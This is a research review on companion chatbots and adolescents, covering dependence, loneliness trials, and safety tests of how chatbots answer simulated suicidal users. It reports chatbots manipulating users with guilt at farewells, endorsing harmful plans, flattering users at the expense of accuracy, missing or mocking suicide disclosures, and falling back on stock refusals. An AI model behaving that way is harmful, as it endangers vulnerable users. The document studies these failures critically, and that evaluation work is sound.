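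Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, examined how often this kind of dependence comes with visible harm. They call it overreliance and use "reliance" for any turning to a chatbot for emotional support. After removing transcripts that consisted only of storytelling, they studied 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, another companion app. Signs of overreliance, such as repeatedly seeking support or doubting one's own judgment, appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, and observable harm appeared in 10.5%.

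In this sample, signs of overreliance were six times as common as visible harm, so counting the signs as harm would greatly exaggerate the danger. But some harm may not appear in transcripts, for example when a user stops seeing friends and never mentions it to the chatbot.

The fullest account of reliance among teenagers comes from Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*. They searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities for terms connected with attachment and overuse. They then used a language model to identify posts whose writers were probably 13 to 17, based on clues such as a stated age or a mention of exams. They extracted relevant quotations automatically and kept only those that matched the original post word for word, which left 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts. Software sorted these into topics, which two of the researchers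 reviewed and combined into seven groups.

| Group of topics, in plain words | Posts | An experience described in it |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot as an always available source of comfort | 1,553 | Saying things that were too embarrassing to tell a person |
| Teenagers' vulnerability, and age restrictions | 401 | Losing a way of coping after an app shut out minors |
| Effects of role-play on identity and memory | 664 | Being unsure whether a remembered event took place in a chat |
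| Characters that turn romantic or sexual against the user's wishes | 801 | Asking a character to stop and having it carry on |
| Emotional dependence | 844 | Giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people |
| Moral, social and academic costs | 1,730 | Choosing the chatbot over preparing for exams |
| Dependence on the company behind the chatbot | 584 | Renewing a subscription because losing access felt unbearable |

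A post can appear in more than one group, so the counts add up to more than 3,930.

Some of these users knew that the chatbot wasn't real. One still felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because this seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another said that, for them, a character had died when a company changed the model behind it. Namvarpour and colleagues conclude that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. Jayathilake and Ma use the term dual consciousness for feeling attached to a character while knowing it is artificial. They regarded it as protective, but the Reddit posts suggest that its protection is limited.

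De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that a chatbot that acts hurt when the user says goodbye appeals both to people's desire for comfort when they are distressed and to their desire to give comfort when somebody else seems distressed. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone apparently in need. De Freitas cites an audit of five companion platforms that found emotionally manipulative responses to farewells on all of them, including appeals to guilt. He suggests, on much the same developmental grounds as Neugnot-Cerioli, that adolescents may be especially susceptible, but this is a prediction.

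Adults grieve for chatbots as well. De Freitas describes research in which Replika users expected to mourn losing their companion more than losing any other technology they were asked about, though less than losing a pet. The guilt and grief in the teenagers' posts are therefore evidence about personas, but they do not show that teenagers differ from adults.

### Why the posts cannot give a rate of harm

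Like the list of lawsuits, the posts don't show how many people used a chatbot and came to no harm. Suppose 800 teenagers write that they cannot stop talking to a chatbot. That is one in ten if 8,000 teenagers use such chatbots and one in ten thousand if 8 million do, but the posts would look the same in either case.

The people who post are also unlikely to be typical. Someone in distress has more reason to write about it than someone who tried a character for an evening and got bored. But posts can also underrepresent distress, since a very isolated 13-year-old may never tell anyone.

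Namvarpour and colleagues' search made a further selection by giving extra points to posts that combined attachment with distress or social difficulties. Their instructions for choosing quotations also put dependence and trouble stopping near the top. This is a sensible way to study overreliance, but it means that the largest group in the table is partly a result of what they searched for. No one checked the writers' ages, and the researchers say that their work does not estimate how common these experiences are and cannot establish cause. It does show that some users, probably teenagers, describe serious trouble in considerable detail.

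### Evidence that chatbots help

The same posts also describe benefits. One user practised romantic conversations with a character and then found the courage to tell a crush how they felt. Another tried out different pronouns with a chatbot, which felt less awkward than trying them with a person. These accounts are as self-selected as the negative ones, so they can't show how often chatbots help.

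Randomised trials can give better evidence, because chance decides who gets the chatbot. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 trials and could combine the results of 21 of them on mental distress. Distress was lower in the chatbot groups by about a third of a standard deviation, so the average person with a chatbot ended up less distressed than roughly 64% of the people without one. Because chatbots are so cheap, a benefit of that size would be worthwhile.

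However, it provides little evidence about a 14-year-old with an AI friend. Feng and colleagues define "adolescents and young adults" as people aged 15 to 39. Most of the chatbots delivered a planned course of exercises, usually based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful thoughts. Eighteen followed fixed rules and ten chose replies from a prepared stock. Only three studies examined chatbots that composed their own replies, as ChatGPT and Character.AI do. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, also note that most reviews have covered older kinds of chatbot. When Feng and colleagues looked only at trials that gave the comparison group an active alternative, such as usual treatment, the chatbots showed no significant advantage.

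Trials with younger patients can be hard to complete. Fujita, Yano and colleagues (2025) reported in *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* that a Japanese trial with young people waiting for psychiatric care was terminated.

Studies of companion chatbots have mostly measured loneliness. In a week-long experiment, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, perhaps because the daily check-ins felt caring, but the chatbot users were significantly less lonely on four of the seven days. De Freitas describes the benefit as temporary relief that does not build up from one session to the next. He also reports a study in which texting daily with a randomly chosen person reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot, although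 the paired people had first met briefly in person.

A longer trial found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Participants were aged 18 to 72, with an average age of 34, and 155 finished the trial.

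Other results from the trial also count against the more alarming predictions. Four weeks after it ended, only 22% of survey respondents who had used the chatbot said they had kept using it, compared with 62% of those who had played the word game. Participants who started with more psychological difficulties did not report a greater effect on their social lives than the others. Those who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported a greater effect, but mostly a good one.

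This is useful evidence that not everyone who tries a companion chatbot becomes dependent on it, but weaker evidence that nobody does. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and a few people could have been badly affected without changing the average much. The participants were also paid to use Replika and told not to share anything sensitive with it, which is very different from a teenager seeking out a character late at night.

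A larger study is less reassuring. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. According to Guingrich and Graziano's summary, participants became slightly less lonely on average but also socialised slightly less. Those who spent longer with the chatbot were lonelier and more dependent on it. All these effects were small, and the study had no group without a chatbot, so the average changes might have happened anyway. The researchers also did not assign people to be heavy users, so heavy use may have increased loneliness, or people who were already lonelier may have talked to the chatbot for longer.

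*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on such chatbots, reaches a similar judgment about the field. The better-supported finding, according to the review, is that therapy chatbots relieve symptoms, though this applies only to that kind of product. The review also reports that dependence on companion chatbots has been documented in some groups of users, but that nobody has yet measured how much of it the chatbots cause across the population.

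### Do companions make children lonely, or do lonely children seek companions?

If children who use companion chatbots are lonelier than other children, the chatbots may have made them lonelier. But children who were already lonely may have turned to chatbots, which researchers call reverse causation. Or something else, such as their parents' divorce or a move to a new school, may lead to both loneliness and chatbot use.

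Kim and colleagues' results fit all these explanations. Anxious children and those with weaker family relationships may like a chatbot that promises to care, or their relationships may have suffered because they already spent so much time with such chatbots. The researchers say they cannot distinguish between these explanations using data from a single point in time.

Some evidence suggests that emotional difficulties often come before reliance on chatbots. Kim and colleagues cite research in which anxiety and depression at age 13 predicted a stronger tendency to use technology for company and escape, which could increase dependence on AI. They also cite a study in which Danish high-school students who had supportive conversations with chatbots were lonelier than those who did not use chatbots. Loneliness could be a cause or a result of these conversations, but the finding is easier to understand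 if some of the students turned to a chatbot because they had nobody else. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* makes the same point about users in general, suggesting that lonely people may come to a companion for a safe substitute for human contact rather than for novelty or fun.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of older people in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, found that those who used AI for companionship were less lonely than those who did not. Among the users, however, those who were more dependent on it were lonelier. These are correlations, so they don't prove that chatbots either relieve or cause loneliness.

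Hu (2026), in *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, surveyed 1,200 Chinese students three times, about eight weeks apart, which helps show which changes came first. Students who felt more supported by chatbots at the second survey tended to be less lonely at the third, but this link was clear only among those who already had good support from family and friends. Feeling supported by a chatbot also predicted more anxiety later about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. The participants were college students, not children, and Hu did not measure whether they saw less of other people, so the study cannot show that chatbots replaced human contact. Still, the results suggest that feeling supported by a chatbot may reduce loneliness in some ways while increasing it in others, and that students with the least support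 from other people may benefit least.

Lonely children may be more likely to seek out companion chatbots, which weakens the claim that the chatbots make children lonely. There would still be a case for safeguards, because the heaviest users would then probably include many children with few other people to turn to. An average effect of zero among paid adults with ordinary social lives would be weak evidence that chatbots are safe for these children. Kirk and colleagues' method of randomly assigning people to more or less friendly chatbots could separate cause from effect among teenagers too, if researchers could protect them well enough to run such a trial.

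## How a companion role changes the answers given to a child in danger

A child who feels close to a chatbot may turn to it in an emergency, as Adam Raine's parents say he did with ChatGPT. Researchers usually test how a chatbot would respond by writing to it as an invented teenager and having someone judge the replies. In three such comparisons, companion chatbots gave worse answers than other chatbots, but it is harder to say whether their personas were the reason.

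### Companions and assistants in an emergency

In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) tested 25 of the most visited chatbots, 15 companions and 10 general assistants. They excluded pornographic products and those built for mental health. One researcher posed as an adolescent with each chatbot in three situations adapted from medical teaching cases: suicidal thoughts, a sexual assault and substance use. Two paediatricians then rated the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot had written the replies.

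| Share of conversations in which the chatbot's answers | Companions (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| were appropriate | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| were empathetic | 42.2% | 93.3% |
| were easy to understand | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| recognised that the user needed further care | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| referred the user to a specific source of help | 11.1% | 73.3% |

All five differences were statistically significant. The empathy ratings are surprising because companion chatbots are supposed to be good at emotional connection. The companions here offered less safety and less comfort, so these results don't support defending them as giving up some safety in exchange for comfort.

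Each chatbot had only one conversation about each emergency, so the results are weak evidence about any single product. The significance tests also treat three conversations with the same chatbot as if they were unrelated. A gap of 61 percentage points in appropriate answers is too wide to result from these problems. However, the researchers didn't repeat the emergencies with an adult user, so they couldn't show whether adolescents got worse answers than adults would have.

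A chatbot may also have to oppose a bad plan when the user is eager for its approval. In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) played three troubled teenagers, each of whom asked ten chatbots to support two harmful or unwise ideas. The ideas included dropping out of school, dating a 24-year-old teacher and spending a month in a bedroom without human contact. Clark praised the chatbots for being supportive and pressed them to take a clear position.

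The chatbots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals. The two companions, Nomi and Replika, endorsed 58%, compared with 25% for the other eight, which were general assistants, therapy apps and Character.AI characters acting as therapists. The 58% is seven of 12, but Clark's table lists five endorsements for Nomi and three for Replika, which would be eight of 12, or 67%. Either figure is only weak evidence about companions in general, because the test included just two.

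All ten chatbots opposed a boy's plan to try cocaine, but nine approved of the plan to spend a month in the bedroom. Three, including both companions, supported a depressed girl's wish to join her AI friends "in eternity", apparently without recognising that she might mean suicide. The chatbots were much better at opposing an obvious danger than one that sounded like self-care or affection. Clark alone chose the chatbots, held the conversations and scored them, so nobody else checked those judgments.

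*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), mostly by researchers at Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, is the largest of the three comparisons. The researchers collected 960 conversations of 20 turns each, in which a language model played six users aged 13 to 68 who were either thinking about suicide or already planning it. The companions were Replika and three Character.AI characters: a best friend, a therapist and a bullying cheerleader. The general assistants were Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

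Another model, GPT-5.4, flagged nine kinds of harmful behaviour in the chatbots' replies, such as agreeing that the user's situation was hopeless or presenting the chatbot as better than human company. A single reply could receive several flags. Companions averaged 15.1 flags per conversation and general assistants 5.0. When users were thinking about suicide, companions directed them to crisis help in only 5.4% of conversations, compared with 82.9% for general assistants. When users had a suicide plan, the rates were 17.9% and 96.7%. In one conversation, a user told Replika that she was about to end her life, and it replied as if wishing her a good night's sleep.

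Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check GPT-5.4's flags against the conversations. GPT-5.4 also came from the same company as one of the assistants it judged. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that relying on one judge may have introduced bias. This possible bias makes small differences between products unreliable, but it is unlikely to account for a threefold gap.

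### Separating the persona from the product

Besides having different personas, companions and general assistants usually come from different companies, which use different models and put different amounts of work into safety. In Brewster and colleagues' sample, all ten assistants had policies on self-harm, but only seven of the 15 companions did. The typical assistant had about 152 million visits a month, and the typical companion had 1.8 million. Companies with more traffic can probably afford more safety work, so a companion from one of them might have done better.

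Clark's results are especially weak evidence about the effect of a role, because Clark asked Nomi and Replika to act as therapists too. Nomi and Replika may have kept their usual manner, but they differed from the other products in many ways besides manner. Even between two therapist characters on Character.AI, one endorsed one proposal and the other endorsed three.

In Liao and colleagues' evaluation, Grok did badly without any companion role. They counted the conversations with high-intensity harm, meaning five or more flags.

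| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more flags |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The gap between Grok and Claude is about as large as the gap between the companions and the safest assistants. A parent who moved a child from a companion to an ordinary assistant could therefore have gained a great deal or almost nothing, depending on the assistant.

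The three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, PipQueak 2, and received similar total numbers of flags. Their roles changed the kind of harm more than the amount. With users who were thinking about suicide, the bully averaged 4.6 flags per conversation for shaming, while the best friend had almost none. The best friend was more likely to agree with users' hopeless beliefs.

The researchers did not test PipQueak 2 as a plain assistant, so they could not measure the effect of giving it a companion role. If it had done just as badly without the role, the model or its safeguards would have been the more likely cause. Without that test, they say, they cannot tell from their data whether the failures came from instructions, training, product design or something else.

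### Changing the manner and keeping the model

A fairer way to test a persona is to keep the same model and change only how it talks. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Users Cannot See*, using GPT-5.6 and about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post under three conditions: without special instructions, as a close friend of the writer, and as the writer's licensed therapist.

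The friend and therapist roles both made the model's replies more comforting. In the friend role, the model agreed more with the writer's view of what had happened and who was to blame, and did less to suggest another view. The therapist role had the opposite effect. The model and the posts were the same, so the instruction must have caused the difference. This is good evidence that a persona can push a model in either direction.

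Users may not notice the change. Raters without clinical training recognised only 60% of the replies that two clinically trained raters agreed had endorsed the writer's view. They also considered the three versions similarly helpful. A company that relied on user ratings could therefore miss the problem. But Chi and colleagues looked only at first replies and did not select posts about emergencies or posts by children. They showed that a friend role encourages agreement but did not show that this harmed anyone.

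The best-known experiment, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), used training to make models warmer. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to make the chatbot's replies in 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

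The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. Errors rose most on medical questions, by 8.6 points. The gap between the warm and original models was 11 points when users stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness.

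A boy in danger who says that nobody would miss him needs sympathy, but he also needs someone to tell him that he is wrong. The experiment tested factual questions, not conversations like his, so it only suggests that a warmer model would be less likely to correct him. The warm models still refused openly harmful requests about as often as the original models did.

Further training can damage a model, whatever tone it teaches. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models' error rates rose by at most 3 points and sometimes fell by as much as 13. Instructing models to be warm also increased errors, but the effect was smaller and less consistent than that of training them to be warm.

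*Nature* published the experiment in April 2026. The average increase in errors was the same as in the first version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), which tested the cold style on only two models.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) have since questioned whether warmth was to blame, in a partial replication titled *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on nearly ten times as many conversations from the same source, making one version of each model with warm replies and another with the original replies. The second version often got worse too. On a test of common misconceptions, for example, one model's score fell from 74% to 65% with either kind of training. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the damage came from training the models on conversations unlike the test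 questions.

This is a good reason to doubt the exact size of the effect Ibrahim and colleagues found, especially in small models. But it doesn't explain why cold training did so little damage to the larger ones. Shi and colleagues also tried warm instructions without training, which rules out their own explanation. Telling GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply reduced its trivia score from 73% to 62%. The same instruction raised another model's mathematics score but halved its medical reasoning score.

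The more useful finding may be that GPT-4o-mini avoided the loss of accuracy on trivia when instructed to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. A chatbot can apparently be kind without agreeing with everything, but its makers have to aim for both.

According to *Beware of Your Po!* (2025), training 95 models for particular roles lowered their average safety score from 98.5 to 74.8, and the risk varied with the character's traits. Some of this drop could again come from the training itself rather than the role. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first answered more harmful requests than models without one, and also refused more harmless requests. As the conversation continued, their answers to harmful requests became more like those of the models without a persona.

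Instructions can make a model safer as well. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbot models in 32,555 simulated conversations with adolescents, based on situations that clinicians wrote. Some conversations included an instruction that gave the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. The models failed 24.9% of the safety checks with this instruction and 43.3% without it.

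With the instruction, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but the models still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. They failed about three quarters of the self-harm checks with or without it. These models had no companion role, so removing such a role would not be enough to make a chatbot notice that a child is in danger. Mock and colleagues tested the models directly rather than through the companies' apps, which may have additional safeguards.

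### Staying in character and pleasing the user

These results fit the way chatbots work. If a girl told Robin, the invented best friend who never breaks character, that she was thinking about suicide, staying in character and keeping her safe would call for different replies. To stay in character, Robin might promise to talk with her all night. A safe reply would ask directly whether she is in danger and urge her to tell an adult, even if that sounds less like Robin. Developers can train a model to put safety first, but the more firmly they train it to stay in character, the more the two aims may conflict.

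In some of the Character.AI replies that Liao and colleagues published, a chatbot playing a best friend described the friend's reactions in the third person, as in a novel, and treated the user's despair as part of the story. It stayed in character throughout and never directed the user to help.

Pleasing the user is a separate problem that can arise without a fictional character. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two ways a model could learn to do this, though neither is proven. People often soften the truth to be kind, so a model trained on their conversations may learn to do the same. People who rate a model's replies may also prefer a warm answer to a correct one. The researchers also note that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o's personality because of sycophancy, which shows that the problem has occurred outside laboratories.

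Companion apps have another reason to avoid disagreement. In *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the American helpline Crisis Text Line argue that a product designed to keep users engaged may have trouble setting the limits a crisis requires. A chatbot friend that objects to a plan, or ends the conversation so that the user will call someone, is doing the right thing but may lose the user's attention.

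Replika's replies are consistent with this explanation. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) examined 1,674 of them from conversations with simulated users who had problems such as depression or an eating disorder. Software classified 39.8% as mainly curious, 20.7% as mainly caring, and almost none as disapproving. About 15% of the replies were harmful, often because they echoed something dangerous or treated it as normal. But Replika played a boyfriend or girlfriend in every conversation, so the study could not show how it would have answered without that role.

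Ordinary assistants can also become less safe when a user objects to their limits. In Mock and colleagues' tests, when a simulated teenager objected to a limit, failures to keep to safe boundaries on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse rose by 10 to 12 percentage points in conversations without the special instruction. Only the teenager's response to the limit had changed.

A model can slip out of its assistant role even without being told to play someone else. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a conversation in which an increasingly isolated user confided in the model Qwen 3 32B. The model began presenting itself as the user's only companion and missed a possible reference to suicide. When the researchers limited how far its internal activity could move away from the assistant role, it gently encouraged the user to contact other people. This is direct evidence that a change of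 persona can affect how a model replies to a user at risk, but it comes from one conversation with one model.

A role that sounds safer does not guarantee safer answers. GPT-5.6 questioned users' views more when it acted as a therapist, yet Character.AI's therapist had the highest rate of high-intensity harm in Liao and colleagues' evaluation. In one conversation, the Character.AI therapist mocked a man who had just disclosed suicidal thoughts. A rule that allowed therapist characters and banned best friends would not have protected users of that app.

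### Products that have changed since the tests

Many of the percentages describe products that have changed. Brewster and colleagues finished analysing their data in July 2025, and Clark published in August. Since then, Character.AI has closed open-ended chat to minors and filed for bankruptcy. Liao and colleagues tested its characters in 2026, after the ban, so their results show what a 13-year-old might have encountered, but only by getting past the company's age restrictions.

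General assistants have changed too. By autumn 2026, researchers were testing GPT-5.6, a successor to the GPT-5.5 in Liao and colleagues' evaluation. Zuromski and colleagues report that newer models respond much better when a simulated teenager openly states a wish to die. These models still struggle with hints spread over several messages, which is how teenagers often talk about suicide. The 2025 results are therefore a poor guide to how any current product would respond, but the gap between companions and most assistants remained in 2026.

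### Children and adults in the same test

Only Liao and colleagues' evaluation compared companions with assistants across users of different ages. The table gives the average number of harmful-behaviour flags per conversation. The last column is the gap between companions and assistants, averaged over the two stages of the crisis.

| Simulated user | Thinking about suicide: companions / assistants | Planning suicide: companions / assistants | Average gap |
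|---|---|---|---|
| Girl, 13 | 9.5 / 6.2 | 16.0 / 6.2 | 6.6 |
| Boy, 17 | 11.6 / 3.0 | 18.3 / 5.1 | 10.9 |
| Man, 19 | 9.5 / 2.8 | 25.2 / 5.9 | 13.0 |
| Woman, 26 | 14.2 / 5.6 | 8.9 / 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Man, 42 | 9.5 / 4.5 | 17.4 / 3.9 | 9.3 |
| Widow, 68 | 11.2 / 6.8 | 29.2 / 7.7 | 13.0 |

Companions did worse than assistants with every user, but on average they did no worse with the children than with the adults. They averaged 13.9 flags per conversation with the two minors and 15.6 with the four adults, while the assistants averaged 5.1 and 5.2. The worst single result was an average of 33.4 flags, in the bullying character's conversations with the 68-year-old widow when she was planning suicide. The gap between companions and assistants was smallest for the 13-year-old girl, partly because the assistants also did relatively badly with her.

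These results do not show that companions are safer for children than for widows, because each age is represented by only one invented person, and the six also differ in their troubles and ways of speaking. The widow longed for her late husband, for example, which gave the chatbots an opportunity to romanticise her death. A different 13-year-old might have received much worse answers.

There is strong evidence that companion products handle emergencies badly, and the experiments make it likely that a friend-like persona is part of the reason. These comparisons do not show that a child gets a worse answer than an adult. So the case for stronger protection has to be that the same bad answer harms a child more, perhaps because a 13-year-old has less experience to judge it by or fewer other places to turn. Experiments with simulated users cannot test that, and Zuromski and colleagues found no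 study that had followed real young people to see how talking to a chatbot affected their risk of suicide or willingness to seek help.

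## How risk changes over weeks of conversation

A chatbot's replies can each seem harmless and still do harm over a month. Suppose the girl who talks to Robin, the invented best friend, writes every evening that she likes Robin better than anyone at school. "I love talking to you too" is a fairly harmless reply on the first evening, and a reviewer who saw it alone would probably pass it on any evening. But if Robin is still giving that reply on the thirtieth evening and has never asked about her classmates, the girl may have stopped trying to make friends.

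The chatbot's replies can also become less safe. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training could degrade as messages accumulated. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

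A chatbot may also miss a danger that only earlier messages reveal. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for such cases, along with short, temporary notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. In OpenAI's own tests of difficult cases involving suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI reports only the improvement, so the remaining failure rate is unclear.

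### Changes within a few messages

*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 715 single questions and 100 conversations of four user messages each, all set in the lives of Chinese adolescents. The best model on the single questions was not the best in the conversations. Even the best model in the conversations, GLM-4-32B, made a risky plan easier in six of the ten conversations in which the user built up a relationship with the chatbot and then appealed to its loyalty or asked it to keep a secret. Ten conversations is a very small sample, and the researchers wrote the user's messages in advance, so the user could not react to the chatbot's replies.

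In *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (Arif, Borah and Mihalcea, 2026), a language model played a child aged 7 to 11 who asked five questions in a row. The answers often got worse, especially those from weaker models, whose worst later answer scored up to 0.96 points below their first on a scale from 1 to 5. This happened mainly because the models fell back on stock refusals and became less supportive. They did not generally give out more harmful information. Telling a model the child's age improved its answers but did not significantly slow the decline.

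### A 30-day simulation

*Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies longer relationships by having invented users each talk to a chatbot for 30 simulated days. In its method, Theater-Stage-Judge (TSJ), the Theater supplies the scenes, the Stage runs the invented user, and the Judge scores the chatbot.

The invented users belong to four age groups: 3 to 6, 7 to 13, 14 to 18 and 19 to 29. Each group has its own six risks, such as letting a small child believe that the chatbot is alive, or making a young adult's decisions for them. Each risk has three users, one each with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability.

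Each simulated day follows the same steps:

1. A language model writes three possible scenes. Some come from templates meant to bring out the risk, and others from templates of ordinary life. A procedure that combines the user's inclinations with chance picks one.
2. The software turns the user's psychological state into an inner monologue. A language model reads it and plays the user, exchanging up to seven rounds of messages with the chatbot.
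3. Another model reads the day's conversation and updates the state, a set of variables such as separation anxiety, each between 0 and 1. No variable can move by more than 0.2 in a day, so a child whose separation anxiety is 0.5 in the morning can reach 0.7 by night but not 0.9.
4. The software stores a short factual summary of the day. The next morning, it gives the chatbot the three stored memories most relevant to the new scene.

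The judge, GPT-4.1, scores the chatbot's safety for each day from 0 to 4, with 4 being the safest. Suppose a small child gives the chatbot a pretend hamburger. The chatbot would score 4 if it thanked the child and explained how living things differ from machines, 1 if it said the hamburger was delicious, and 0 if it said it would starve unless the child charged it. When a day scores 0 or 1, the judge looks for earlier replies that led to the problem, and the software takes one point off the score for each day with such a reply.

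Three experts scored 100 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores. The judge's scores agreed well with the experts' consensus, at 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The researchers tested six models on 24 risks with three users each, for a total of 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days.

### How the study measures decline

Shen and colleagues compare each trial with its own first day. On any later day, they average all the trial's scores so far and check whether the result is at least as high as the first day's score. They report the percentage of trials that pass this check, which they call retained.

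| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial A: score (average so far) | 3 (3.00) | 3 (3.00) | 2 (2.67) |
| Trial B: score (average so far) | 2 (2.00) | 3 (2.50) | 3 (2.67) |
| Trials retained | 100% | 100% | 50% |

By day 3 both trials have the same average, but only trial A counts as having declined, because it started higher.

In the simulation, about 47% of trials were still retained on day 30. Nearly all of the drop came in the first 20 days, with only 1.39 percentage points after that. Shen and colleagues conclude that a stable estimate of risk takes about 20 days, or 140 rounds of messages, and that shorter tests make chatbots look safer than they are.

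The measure counts a trial as retained even if it starts badly and stays bad, so a chatbot that scored 1 every day would have a perfect record. But a single 3 permanently removes a trial that started at 4, the top score. This may be why GPT-5, the safest model on average, had only 43.1% of its trials retained on day 30, while DeepSeek-V3, the least safe on average, had 45.8%. Shen and colleagues recognise the problem and say that the measure must be read together with the average scores. Emotional dependence, for instance, was one of the weakest areas on average but had comparatively high retention, because the replies were poor from the beginning.

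A harder problem is that the percentage can fall even when the chatbot is not becoming less safe. A chatbot that is equally safe every day might have an 80% chance of scoring 3 and a 20% chance of scoring 2. One trial in five would then start at 2 and could never fall below its first score. Every other trial would start at 3 and drop out permanently the first time it scored 2. The share retained on day *t* is therefore 0.2 + 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>, which is 84% on day 2, 31% on day 10, 21% on day 20 and 20% on day 30. This curve falls steeply at first and is almost flat by day 20.

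The real chatbots may well have become less safe, but a falling curve of this kind can't prove it. Average scores for each day would be better evidence. The flattening after day 20 also doesn't mean that risk has stopped growing, because one more score hardly changes an average of 20. The advice to test for longer still holds, because one day's score is a poor guide to a month of use, whether chatbots get worse or merely vary.

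### Age in the simulation

The age groups ranked differently on the two measures. In the table, retention is the average percentage of trials retained over the 30 days.

| Age group | Average safety (0 to 4) | Average retention | Chatbot's role | Model playing the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 | 2.91 | 55.3% | "Bobo", a small child's companion | GPT-4o |
| 7–13 | 3.17 | 54.5% | "Tutor Book", a school helper | Qwen-Max |
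| 14–18 | 3.17 | 51.3% | "Sister Lucy", an emotional-support companion | Llama-4-Maverick |
| 19–29 | 2.64 | 56.1% | "Mingfei", a very human-like companion | GPT-4o |

Retention was lowest for the adolescents, here aged 14 to 18, and was still falling late in the month. Shen and colleagues suggest that a single conversation with a teenager may contain only suitable reassurance, while repeated conversations encourage the teenager to confide more and test the chatbot's limits more subtly. That is plausible, but the highest and lowest groups differ by less than five percentage points, or about five of the 108 trials in each group, which could easily be chance.

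Average safety was lowest for the young adults, but this does not show that they are at greater risk than children, because the judge scored each age group on different questions. The two lowest scores among all 24 risks were for encouraging independence (1.92) and helping the user connect with other people (2.06), which the judge scored only for the young adults' chatbot. A chatbot for 4-year-olds might have done just as badly on them.

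The chatbot's role also changed with the user's age, from a school helper for the 7- to 13-year-olds to a very human-like companion for the young adults. The model that simulated the user changed as well, and GPT-4o simulated both of the groups with the lowest average scores. A fair comparison would change only the user's age and keep the questions, the role and the simulating model the same.

No real people took part, either. The scores describe what the chatbots wrote, and another model generated the changes in the invented users' anxiety. A real 20-year-old might be unbothered by a reply that would upset a 5-year-old.

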